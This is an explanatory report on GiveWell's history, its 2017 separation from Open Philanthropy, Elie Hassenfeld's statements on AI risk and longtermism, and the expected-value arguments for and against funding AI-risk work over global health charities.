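# GiveWell and effective altruism's turn toward AI risk and longtermism

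## What is GiveWell, and why did it separate from Open Philanthropy in 2017?

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches where a donation does the most good per dollar and publishes its findings. It mostly recommends global health programs in poor countries. GiveWell also helped start the effective altruism movement, and between 2011 and 2017 it housed the project that became Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

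GiveWell began with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate. They researched charities in their spare time and found that charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded. Private foundations had such information but refused to share it, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and turned the project into a full-time organization.

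GiveWell says its researchers estimate how much a program accomplishes, in lives saved or improved, for each dollar spent, rather than focusing on a charity's administrative and fundraising costs. The best-known result is a short list of top charities. In June 2025, according to the EA Forum's entry on GiveWell, the list included Malaria Consortium's program of preventive malaria medicine, the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated nets, and Helen Keller International's vitamin A program. Most of GiveWell's grant money now goes to other programs. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and $309 million of that year's funding went to programs other than the top charities (GiveWell, 2026).

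Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. GiveWell was founded in 2007, two years before the movement's usual starting date.

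Besides comparing charities that work on the same problem, such as malaria, effective altruists ask whether that problem is the right one to work on. They call this comparison of whole problem areas cause prioritization. Coefficient Giving (2025) uses three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. Longtermism and concern about AI risk have shifted these comparisons away from global health. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. People often hold both concerns, but someone who expects powerful AI within a decade can worry about it purely for the sake of people alive today.

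GiveWell works on near-term giving, where the intended benefits reach people alive now or soon and researchers can largely measure them. Measuring the benefits of a grant meant to make a global catastrophe less likely is much harder. For goals like this, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

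### How the movement's attention moved

Open Philanthropy published a short investigation of AI risk in 2015, when it was still part of GiveWell and was deciding whether to make the subject a priority. In a fuller statement in 2016, Karnofsky, who had once criticized the case for such work but had since changed his mind, defined "transformative AI" and argued that there was a greater than 10% chance that someone would develop it by 2036. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, published by Open Philanthropy, includes both documents and dates the start of Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking to about the same time. The program has since made more than 570 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*.

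Surveys of the wider movement show a slower change. Global health and poverty clearly led the first EA Survey, in 2015. In 2019 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, still found global poverty first, followed by climate change and then AI risk. By 2024 AI risks had tied with global health and poverty. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), based on about 1,850 responses, found that about 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Slightly more gave the highest rating to AI risks (35%) than to global health and poverty (30%).

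Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. On average, they gave 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. Support for near-term human causes, the kind GiveWell favors, was stronger among less engaged respondents, who gave them 45.8% and longtermist causes 29.7%. Highly engaged respondents gave near-term human causes 29.6% and longtermist causes 38.9%.

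Growing concern about AI risk did not bring a general conversion to longtermism. When Pedersen and Moss asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, respondents split into two camps, and average agreement was slightly lower than in 2022. Respondents who rated AI risk highly gave far more to longtermist causes, but that category's label also mentioned global catastrophic risks, so it would have attracted people worried about the next ten years too. The trend is also hard to interpret because different people answer each survey. Rethink Priorities cautioned in 2019 that, without following the same individuals, it could not tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had joined or responded.

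Funding seems to have shifted toward AI less than opinion has. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI" (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Exact figures are hard to find. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of several funders' grant records, at first suggested that AI was drawing funding away from global health. Readers then supplied missing grants, and its author withdrew some of the conclusions. In the corrected data, GiveWell's funding held steady but did not keep pace with the movement's total. One reader noted that Open Philanthropy's public database might lack up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, which would make AI's share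 look smaller than it was.

### From GiveWell Labs to a separate company

Open Philanthropy, which came to fund a great deal of AI work, began as GiveWell Labs, a project meant to loosen GiveWell's own rules. In September 2011, Karnofsky (2011) explained in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* that GiveWell's researchers had been choosing areas of focus in advance and disqualifying charities outside them. GiveWell Labs would consider any giving opportunity, whatever its form or sector. Karnofsky expected it to take about a quarter of research time, with the rest going to the existing search for outstanding aid charities, though he said the distinction between the two might disappear over time.

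A large donor was part of the reason for the separation. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. In June 2012, Karnofsky told readers that Good Ventures and GiveWell would work as one team from then on, according to the EA Forum's *Cari Tuna*. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Good Ventures paid for most of the project's running costs and most of the grants it identified.

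By 2016, GiveWell's offshoot, the Open Philanthropy Project, accounted for more than half of its operating costs. GiveWell (2017) told its donors in *GiveWell as an organization* that the legal entity had spent about $5.5 million on operations in 2016, including $3.5 million on the Open Philanthropy Project. It had 35 employees and was in effect running two teams. Management had hoped to complete a legal split by the end of 2016 but missed that date.

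GiveWell separated from Open Philanthropy by selling assets to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC. Three members of GiveWell's board had a conflict of interest because they would also have roles at the buyer. Tuna would help manage and fund it, Karnofsky would manage it and work for it, and Hassenfeld would be a manager and consultant. GiveWell's June 2017 announcement explained that the board therefore set up a sub-committee without them, consisting of Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer. GiveWell hired outside lawyers, and a valuation firm to estimate the market value of the assets, which included intellectual property. The sub-committee then negotiated a term sheet and recommended it to the full board.

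On 25 April 2017 the board members without conflicts of interest unanimously approved the main terms of the sale. The price was $2.65 million, which the board judged to be fair market value. Ogden and Sarah Ward, GiveWell's director of operations, negotiated the final agreements, and the sale closed on 31 May. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy became separate organizations on 1 June. Fifteen employees left GiveWell for the new company, including Karnofsky, who had been co-executive director with Hassenfeld. Hassenfeld stayed on as GiveWell's sole executive director.

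### The reasons each side gave

GiveWell said that separating would preserve its mission and clarify its brand, which centered on outstanding charities that were cost-effective and backed by strong evidence. It described the sale as formalizing what had already been the practice for several years, and told donors that little would change for them.

Open Philanthropy explained the split more frankly and in more detail. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that if the two groups had met for the first time that year, they "would not make the decision to merge". GiveWell served many individual donors and looked for proven programs that could absorb more money. Open Philanthropy served a few major philanthropists and looked for important, neglected causes with a large possible upside, and it was comfortable with judgment calls that others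 might dispute.

Karnofsky thought the shared name was hurting both organizations. Some people assumed that Open Philanthropy demanded GiveWell's standard of evidence and so misunderstood what it was looking for. Open Philanthropy's "significantly more debatable work" could also damage GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial research. Separate brands and finances would let a donor support one without appearing to endorse the other.

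He also gave a legal reason that does not appear in GiveWell's announcement. A limited liability company could more freely recommend investments, or gifts to groups without the usual charitable tax status. However, donations toward its running costs would not be tax-deductible.

### Was it a quarrel over AI?

Neither announcement of the split mentions AI, though a common reading is that GiveWell's founders fell out over it. Karnofsky's examples of unconventional giving are an investment in plant-based meat, housing advocacy in Washington and possible support for district attorney candidates. The omission proves little, because both organizations were writing for donors and had no reason to air a grievance. The timing partly fits a dispute over AI, since talks about a split began more than a year before June 2017, close to when Open Philanthropy started making AI grants. The phrase "debatable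 work" could easily have covered those grants.

The two organizations also disagreed about where money would do the most good. In late 2016 Open Philanthropy tentatively guessed that the last dollar it would ever give had a higher expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. It therefore advised Good Ventures to cap its giving to those charities at $50 million for the year. GiveWell reported this in its annual review, and estimated that over $100 million of very strong opportunities had gone unfunded. GiveWell did not connect the guess to AI in the review. The cap was also less of a retreat than it sounds, because Good Ventures had given the recommended charities about $45 million in 2015, excluding one exceptional grant, as Natalie Crispin of GiveWell pointed out in a comment.

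The terms of the separation are better evidence than the wording of the announcements, and they suggest it was amicable. Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board. Hassenfeld joined the board of the new company, which pledged to give any profits from its first three years to GiveWell's top charities. The documents suggest that the two teams separated because they had different donors and different standards of evidence, and no longer had much reason to share a name. AI risk was one of several causes that only Open Philanthropy would fund. The teams may well have disagreed about it privately, but nothing in the published record shows that this led to the split.

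### The ties that remained

For some time the separation was mainly formal. The two organizations still shared an office, on a lease that ran to March 2019, and Open Philanthropy planned to donate GiveWell's share of the space. Hassenfeld spent 10–20% of his time on Open Philanthropy's work, as he had for several years. About nine other GiveWell employees provided services to the new company and tracked their hours so GiveWell could bill for them.

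The boards overlapped even more. GiveWell's *Changes in Board Membership (April 2019)* (2019) lists the five members of its board after a round of resignations that month. Three of them were Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld, whom the board had kept out of the sale two years earlier. Karnofsky has since left both GiveWell's board and Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with GiveWell. For most of its history it had worked mostly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders treated the two as one organization. By 2025 it was advising many other donors and wanted a name that reflected this, according to its post *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It remains close to GiveWell, its former parent. GiveWell wrote in December 2025 that the two discuss research questions and sometimes evaluate funding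 opportunities jointly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Under a cap published in GiveWell's *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (2017), Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together pay no more than 20% of GiveWell's own running costs.

Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, is still a director of GiveWell, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, is still on Coefficient Giving's Board of Managers. GiveWell's other directors include Norma Altshuler, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on global aid policy, and Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, according to GiveWell's *Our People*. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic. The heads of two organizations that receive GiveWell grants, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Evidence Action,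 serve on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Amodei recuses herself from GiveWell board decisions about those two organizations, according to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated May 2025).

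## What has Elie Hassenfeld said about AI risk, longtermism and the choice of causes?

Hassenfeld runs GiveWell and sits on the board of Coefficient Giving, which funds both global health and work on AI risk, so he is unusually well placed to compare the two. In public, he has mostly addressed the narrower question of why GiveWell works on global health. He did not mention AI in long interviews in 2020 and 2022. He has given different reasons for GiveWell's focus on different occasions, and only some of them would help a donor choose between causes.

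### Leaving other causes to other people

In 2020, Nathan Labenz interviewed Hassenfeld for the online edition of EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. At the time, Hassenfeld also helped oversee Open Philanthropy's work and chaired the global health fund at EA Funds, which makes grants with donors' pooled money. Labenz observed that the movement had begun with global poverty and had since taken up more speculative causes, and asked what Hassenfeld thought of the shift. In the transcript, *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, he called work on humanity's long-term future, animal welfare and building the movement "exceptionally valuable". He was glad that other groups did this work, because it let GiveWell concentrate on the area that suited its position, culture and comparative advantage.

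Comparative advantage is the economist's term for being the one who gives up least by doing a particular job. Hassenfeld's argument has four steps:

1. The other causes, including the long-term future, matter a great deal.
2. Other people, donors and organizations already work on them.
3. GiveWell's skills and culture suit global health, and it would add little elsewhere.
4. GiveWell should therefore specialize in global health.

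Hassenfeld gave the example of farm animal welfare, which he said GiveWell was not considering "today" because others were doing that work. He implied, but did not say, that the same reasoning applied to the long-term future.

Hassenfeld's argument is a sound case for dividing up the work. Kidney specialists can defend their specialty without claiming that kidneys matter more than hearts. But the argument does not put global health above AI risk, and it would hold just as well if he privately thought AI risk more important. It is therefore of little help to a donor who has not yet picked a cause. GiveWell has staff who have spent years learning to evaluate health programs and could not easily switch, whereas a donor can give to either cause and needs to know where the next dollar would do more good.

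Hassenfeld's argument also depends on an unstated assumption. If work on AI risk were thousands of times more valuable than work on malaria, GiveWell's researchers might do more good by retraining, even if they were never very good at their new jobs. He must therefore think either that the gap is smaller or that the AI field has little use for people like them, which is compatible with a wide range of views about AI.

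### Why not take more long shots?

In March 2022, Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, asked Hassenfeld why GiveWell did not take more 1% chances at enormous amounts of good if it wanted to maximize expected value. Work to prevent a catastrophe is often a bet of this kind, though Hassenfeld did not mention AI or longtermism in his answer.

In Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022), Hassenfeld said that GiveWell values a 10% chance of 100 units of good the same as a certain 10 units. He said that Open Philanthropy looked for rare, very large successes, while GiveWell's comparative advantage lay in bets with a chance of success somewhere above 25%. He added that if Open Philanthropy did not exist, it would be great to create it.

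Another reason, Hassenfeld said, is that people at GiveWell tend to be skeptical and are less likely to believe in the 1% chance of a huge result. Their estimate of a program's value after a week of research is nearly always much higher than their estimate three months later. A program may depend on 50 things going right, and a quick calculation assumes they all will. This experience had made him wary of multiplying a very big number by a small probability.

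This point, unlike comparative advantage, bears directly on a donor's choice of cause. If early estimates of long shots run too high, a donor comparing a long shot with malaria nets should lower the estimate for the long shot. Hassenfeld's evidence doesn't settle by how much, because it came from health and poverty programs and he did not extend it to other fields. He also acknowledged that someone could argue that cost-effectiveness estimates miss 80% of what really matters, and he did not think that betting on great people or on innovation was obviously worse than GiveWell's approach.

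GiveWell has supported some long shots, so uncertainty alone does not explain why it leaves AI risk to others. Hassenfeld thought that treating children for parasitic worms more likely than not had a fairly limited effect, but GiveWell recommended it at the time because one strong trial had found large gains in income many years later.

Greenberg also asked where Hassenfeld would donate if he could not follow GiveWell's recommendations. "I'll cheat," Hassenfeld replied, and chose Open Philanthropy, though he did not know whether it accepted donations. His answer suggests that he trusted its judgment across causes, including AI risk, but Open Philanthropy also funded global health, so the answer is not evidence that he favored its AI work in particular.

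### Donor events after the collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. On 7 December, at GiveWell's online year-end event, donors asked whether the collapse explained why GiveWell now expected to raise less money. Hassenfeld blamed the general fall in stocks and cryptocurrencies instead, according to the transcript from GiveWell (2022). FTX had given $1.5 million to the top charities, less than 1% of what GiveWell expected to raise that year, and it was more interested in longtermism than in GiveWell. Hassenfeld also said that GiveWell's growth had come mainly from a few very large donors, the biggest being Open Philanthropy, and mostly not from the effective altruism community.

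Here Hassenfeld referred to longtermism directly, but only to describe a donor's interests. He came closer to discussing its substance when Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist interviewing him, asked whether GiveWell considered how the world might change over ten years, mentioning climate change, migration and the difficulty of forecasting technology. He replied that GiveWell mostly does not try to forecast that far ahead and favors shorter-term effects that are easier to measure. He hoped this approach reflected humility about the future. Piper later brought up AI in a list of subjects she covered that she thought were outside GiveWell's scope.

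A rule against relying on ten-year forecasts would exclude much of the case for work on AI risk before anyone had examined it. The rule makes sense for an organization that wants to check its own results, but it is less persuasive as advice to donors. A donor who is unsure what the next decade will bring might reasonably pay to guard against its worst outcomes.

In a June 2023 interview, *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Hassenfeld answered critics who wanted GiveWell to give more weight to economic growth and wellbeing. When he and the writer Matt Yglesias spoke to donors in New York that December, someone asked about urgent crises such as those in Gaza and Sudan. According to GiveWell (2023), Hassenfeld replied that GiveWell looked for places where donations would change the most, rather than trying to select the most important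 problems. He said these places made up "a very small range of all the issues that matter".

Another questioner asked about changing whole systems instead of helping individuals. Hassenfeld said that GiveWell prefers grants with some form of feedback loop, so that it can learn fairly soon whether it made a good decision. He called this "clearly a weakness" compared with an ideal GiveWell that could measure everything. GiveWell also leaves effects on carbon emissions out of its analysis, though he said it would include them in a perfect world. He said he could imagine GiveWell taking on less measurable work in the future.

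### Which causes did GiveWell compare?

Hassenfeld has sometimes claimed more than comparative advantage supports. He told donors in 2022 that GiveWell focuses on low- and middle-income countries because "that's where we think dollars can do the most good". Taken literally, this ranks GiveWell's programs above every alternative, including work on AI risk.

The comparisons Hassenfeld has described are much narrower. In an August 2025 episode of *Rational Reminder*, a Canadian investing podcast, he recalled that GiveWell at first studied social programs in New York City as well as aid overseas. A place in a better school for a child from a low-income family cost between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, while a few thousand dollars could save a young child's life abroad. The size of that difference led GiveWell to concentrate on poor countries.

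In 2022, Hassenfeld told Clearer Thinking that, as a rough estimate, helping some of the world's poorest people might do 100 times as much good as helping an average poor American. Choosing the best available program might multiply the good by another ten. These figures give donors a strong reason to prefer poor countries to rich ones, but they don't help donors compare global poverty with AI risk.

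### GiveWell and the effective altruism label

Hassenfeld has become more reserved about effective altruism, at least when he speaks for GiveWell. In 2020 he told the EA Global audience that he was very proud to be part of their community. He said he had enjoyed listening to a podcast interview with Toby Ord, whose new book was about threats to humanity's survival, after finishing his day's work at GiveWell.

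Five years later, a host of Rational Reminder asked whether Bankman-Fried's association with the movement had affected GiveWell. Hassenfeld replied that GiveWell was older than both the movement and its name. It had once published a blog post about being part of effective altruism, but it had never fully adopted that identity. He thought this had "helped insulate" it from the scandal. GiveWell had returned about $1.5 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. The indirect effects worried him more, because people had once viewed the ideas surrounding GiveWell almost entirely positively. He said this tailwind might now be a headwind, though he could not tell how strong.

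The podcast's episode notes describe GiveWell as "distancing" itself from the effective altruism label, but Hassenfeld said only that GiveWell had never fully adopted it. GiveWell's ties to the movement were closer than a listener might have gathered. It helped start the movement, and Hassenfeld, its chief executive, had chaired one of the movement's funds. He did not reject the movement's ideas, and said that some were obviously very similar to GiveWell's.

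In December 2025 Hassenfeld appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, whose host has long supported GiveWell. GiveWell described the episode as a conversation about the rigor and methods behind its grants.

### Where he gives his own money

In GiveWell's *Staff Members' Personal Donations for Giving Season 2025* (2025), Hassenfeld wrote that his family planned to give 80% of its annual donation to GiveWell's All Grants Fund. The fund can support any program GiveWell recommends, including research and newer organizations. He chose it because it gives GiveWell's staff the most flexibility to direct money where they think it will do the most good.

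Another 10% would go to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, because he considered it an unusually transparent and straightforward way to help. The last 10% would go to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity. Hassenfeld wrote that he had chosen to prioritize human welfare in his career and giving, but that factory farming caused enormous preventable suffering and was neglected. On Clearer Thinking, he had disavowed things he wrote when younger about not taking animal welfare seriously.

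He listed no gift for work on AI risk or the long-term future. In 2020 he had grouped the long-term future with animal welfare as valuable work that other organizations could do, but only animal welfare received any of his own money. This is weak evidence that he ranks animal welfare higher as a place for his donations. He did not explain the choice, but he may think that AI organizations already have enough money from large donors, or that a family's gift would make little difference to them.

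Two of Hassenfeld's colleagues chose differently. Calum Best, a chief of staff at GiveWell, gave about 80% of his donations to animal charities and the rest to organizations trying to make advanced AI less risky. Teryn Mattox, the director of research, had moved all her family's significant giving to farmed animal welfare since joining GiveWell. She was comfortable with this because she already spent her working days helping the global poor. People can evidently believe in GiveWell's work without thinking that most of their donations should go to global health.

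### A promise to tell donors about better options

When GiveWell announced Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment in July 2026, it promised to tell donors if its funding ever grows to the point where it believes "there are more effective options". GiveWell funds the most cost-effective programs it can find but accepts less cost-effective ones as its expected funding rises, so at some point a donor's next dollar could do more good elsewhere.

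GiveWell did not say whether "more effective options" includes causes such as AI risk. The phrase could cover them, but the post discusses only global health and development. Even GiveWell's team for new areas was looking at subjects such as medical oxygen and shortages of essential medicines.

GiveWell had faced a similar situation at the end of 2021, when it expected to raise more money than it could immediately spend well and told donors so. When Greenberg asked about this in early 2022, Hassenfeld said it would not be crazy for a donor to keep the money and give it in two or three years, though he still recommended giving at once. This was candid advice from someone whose job was to raise money, but the alternative he discussed was giving to GiveWell's recommendations later, not giving to another cause.

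GiveWell can keep a promise about global health with the research it already does. To keep a promise that covered every cause, it would have to compare its programs with work on AI risk, and so rely on the kind of long-range forecasts that Hassenfeld said it mostly avoids. Until GiveWell says it makes such comparisons, donors can't infer from its silence that it still considers global health the better choice.

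## Does the case for evidence-backed giving survive the longtermist objection?

Donors who prefer malaria nets to work on AI risk usually argue that the evidence for nets is far better. Longtermists reply that better evidence is a poor reason to choose nets if AI risk work could do millions of times as much good. The strength of that reply depends partly on how GiveWell makes its estimates, which involve more guesswork than "evidence-backed" might suggest.

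### From a donation to a death averted

GiveWell starts with trials that measured a program's effects. For malaria nets it looks, where it can, at deaths from all causes, because records often give the wrong cause of death. It then adjusts the trial results for uncertainty. Hassenfeld told Rob Wiblin in a 2023 podcast interview that programs tend to run better in a trial than at full scale (Wiblin and Harris 2023). In one study of nets, researchers visited homes at about four in the morning to check that people were sleeping under the nets. GiveWell once recommended a charity called No Lean Season after several randomized trials found a big effect, but the larger program did not have the same effect.

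Some of the adjustments are drastic. GiveWell multiplies one deworming result by 0.1, because it finds the result so strange and uncertain.

Seasonal malaria medicine, the program of one of GiveWell's top charities, shows how a donation becomes an estimate of deaths averted. Children take a three-day course of medicine. A health worker watches them take the first dose and caregivers give the other two at home. GiveWell lowers its estimate by 6% to allow for missed doses, according to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). The other figures below are round numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic:

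1. At $10 per child, $1 million pays for 100,000 children.
2. If 5 in every 1,000 would otherwise die of malaria, 500 of them would die without the program.
3. If the medicine prevents half of those deaths, it averts 250.
4. The 6% adjustment reduces this to 235.
5. Each death averted therefore costs about $4,300.

GiveWell's actual results are similar in size. It directed $397 million in 2024 and expected this to save 74,000 lives, according to a summary of its newsletter in Longterm Wiki's *August 2025 Updates*. That is about $5,400 per life, though some of the money may have gone to programs that mainly raise incomes.

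GiveWell also counts the extra money that children may earn as adults if they avoid disease. To combine this with deaths averted, it uses moral weights, which are numbers that compare the value of different benefits, such as averting a death and doubling someone's income. GiveWell funded a survey in Ghana and Kenya that asked people how they would make such trade-offs. But Hassenfeld told Wiblin that moral weights were not a "mature" part of GiveWell's work. GiveWell states the result as a multiple of its benchmark, a fixed amount of good per dollar. It normally funds only programs above a threshold multiple, which it lowered in 2026.

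GiveWell can check many of its guesses. It has said that the 6% adjustment could be wrong in either direction, and it explained in August 2026 that it is paying for blood tests in Burkina Faso to see whether children take the later doses. Funders of AI safety can check whether a research project produced useful results, but they have no comparable test of whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

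### Why a huge estimate may deserve little weight

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky defended the organization's preference for strong evidence. He was answering people who ranked charities by rough calculations of expected value. Some of them argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them a higher expected value than other charities.

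Karnofsky replied that a rough estimate should move a person only part of the way from what they already believed toward the estimate. His example was the review site BeerAdvocate, which gave every beer the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars, before counting the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored about 3.97, while one with a hundred scored about 4.88.

The same reasoning applies to charities. A donor begins with a prior, a view of how much good a typical donation does and how widely donations vary. Suppose the prior follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and variance *v*. A new estimate *x* has an error with variance *e*, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The adjusted value is then:

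*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *v* / (*v* + *e*)

Suppose a donor's prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 10 for one charity, with an error of 2, becomes 5.5. An estimate of 1,000 for another, with an error of 1,000, becomes about 1.004. The second charity ends up well behind the first, despite an estimate a hundred times higher, because that estimate is so uncertain that the donor should almost ignore it. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

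Karnofsky's assumptions also address a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to harm a vast number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. A literal calculation favors paying, since the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. Under these assumptions, a bigger threat backed by no better evidence should carry less weight.

Karnofsky also had practical objections. If donors took rough estimates literally, charities would gain by making bold claims and hiding details that might disprove them. GiveWell soon had an example of how badly published figures could mislead. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* described serious flaws in a leading source of such figures for aid programs.

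### The result depends on the prior

A normal distribution has thin tails, which means extreme values are almost impossible. In the example above, a value of 1,000 lies about 500 standard deviations from the mean, so the donor has almost ruled out such a charity before looking at any evidence.

A prior with a heavier tail makes extraordinary charities more plausible. A common choice is the log-normal distribution, in which charities differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Karnofsky noted that his analysis still works here if the formula is applied to logarithms, but the results can look very different. Suppose a typical charity has a value of 1 and charities commonly differ by a factor of 10. If an estimate of 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of 10, the adjusted midpoint is about 32. If it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the midpoint is about 2.

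The heavier tail seems more realistic for charity. Hassenfeld's rough figures, a hundredfold gain from helping the very poor and another tenfold from choosing the best program, describe differences in multiples. If the tail is heavier, Karnofsky's argument is still a good reason for donors to discount weak estimates heavily, but they can't dismiss work on AI risk just because the claimed benefits are enormous, and have to ask how good the evidence is. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formal model, and said he would probably keep his view even if the model proved flawed.

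### The case for strong longtermism

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the best-known version of the longtermist argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. A benefit matters equally whenever it occurs, so a life in a thousand years counts as much as a life today.
2. The future may contain vastly more people than the present. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, or a trillion trillion.
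3. People today can do things that improve that future on average, such as making extinction or a permanent AI catastrophe less likely.
4. The best of these actions therefore have a much higher expected value than the best ways of helping people now.

They add that when the stakes are this high and the personal cost is modest, people ought to choose one of those actions.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the argument with AI. They suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate, or a hundred lives on their most restricted one. A gift of $100 to GiveWell's programs saves about a fiftieth of a life.

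The result of this calculation depends mostly on the number of future people. If the same $1 billion protected only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, it would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, and GiveWell's programs would save more lives for the money. But if the spending cut the risk by ten times as much, work on AI would cost $1,250 per life and would be more cost-effective even without counting future people. Donors who reject longtermism therefore still need a view on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce that risk.

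Nobody has measured the figure of 0.001 percentage points, or anything like it, and Karnofsky's 2011 argument applies fully to it. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list such cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case, along with the worry that expected value gives too much influence to tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

### Nobody knows the long-run effects of malaria nets either

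Critics of longtermism often reply that the distant future is too unpredictable to act on. A policy meant to make AI safer might slow careful companies and help reckless ones, and nobody can say what difference it will make in a thousand years.

However, bed nets have unpredictable long-run effects too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about the future. One kind arises with acts like helping someone across a road, which might slightly delay traffic, change which children are later conceived and so alter centuries of history. There is no reason to expect these changes to be good rather than bad, so a person can reasonably treat them as canceling out.

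Giving to charity creates a harder problem, which Greaves called complex cluelessness. Saving children's lives may affect population, economic growth, politics and the environment. There are serious reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no agreed way to weigh them. These effects could easily be larger than the benefit of averting those deaths. GiveWell leaves carbon emissions out of its analysis, which simplifies its estimates but doesn't change the emissions themselves.

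So ignorance of the distant future is a weak argument for preferring nets. Nets do very well if a donor sets the distant future aside and compares only foreseeable effects. But this assumes that unforeseen effects should not decide the matter, which is much of what longtermists dispute. Ignorance is also a weaker objection to AI work for a donor who expects the danger within a decade or two.

### Karnofsky's change of priorities

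Karnofsky later made AI risk his own priority. He included it in a 2016 essay on three issues he had changed his mind about. Open Philanthropy says it began funding work on AI risk partly because it thought AI could be transformative. In a 2021 series of posts, Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in history because advanced AI might greatly speed up science and technology.

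Holden Karnofsky's later support for work on AI risk was only partly a reversal. In 2011 he had objected to multiplying an enormous benefit by a tiny, poorly supported probability. By 2016 he was arguing that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. A person can accept the 2011 argument and still work on AI risk if they find the evidence for the danger good enough. But the argument cannot settle the choice of cause by itself, since Karnofsky made it and later came to favor a cause whose results are very hard to measure.

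### How Hassenfeld meets large abstract arguments

Hassenfeld has never published a detailed reply to strong longtermism. The closest he has come is his 2023 interview with Wiblin, where he answered two other critiques that, if correct, would require GiveWell to rethink its whole approach.

John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt argued in 2020 that economic growth matters far more than the health programs GiveWell favors. They said rich countries escaped poverty mostly by becoming more productive, so donors should fund research and advocacy for better economic policy. They estimated that China's faster growth after 1977 was worth about $14 trillion. If economists had raised the chance of China's change of strategy by just 4 percentage points, that would be worth $560 billion. By their estimate, all the world's economists cost about $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years.

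Hassenfeld conceded a good deal. GiveWell had looked at growth only briefly, and he thought an ideal GiveWell would have spent a year on it or paid Halstead and Hillebrandt to find specific projects. He then gave three replies:

- Economists do not clearly agree on which policies poor countries should adopt.
- The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and many think tanks already work on growth.
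- Pushing a country toward the wrong policy could do harm.

He said it was hard to work out what was true "from such a high level". He had "absolutely no idea" what to fund to raise growth in a given country, but he could imagine paying people to look for answers.

His replies apply only partly to AI risk. Experts disagree about what would make AI safer, and some well-meant work could backfire. But AI safety has no backer comparable to the World Bank, so his point about existing efforts is weaker here. His preference for concrete projects is also a better reason to investigate a cause, as Open Philanthropy did with AI in 2015, than to dismiss it.

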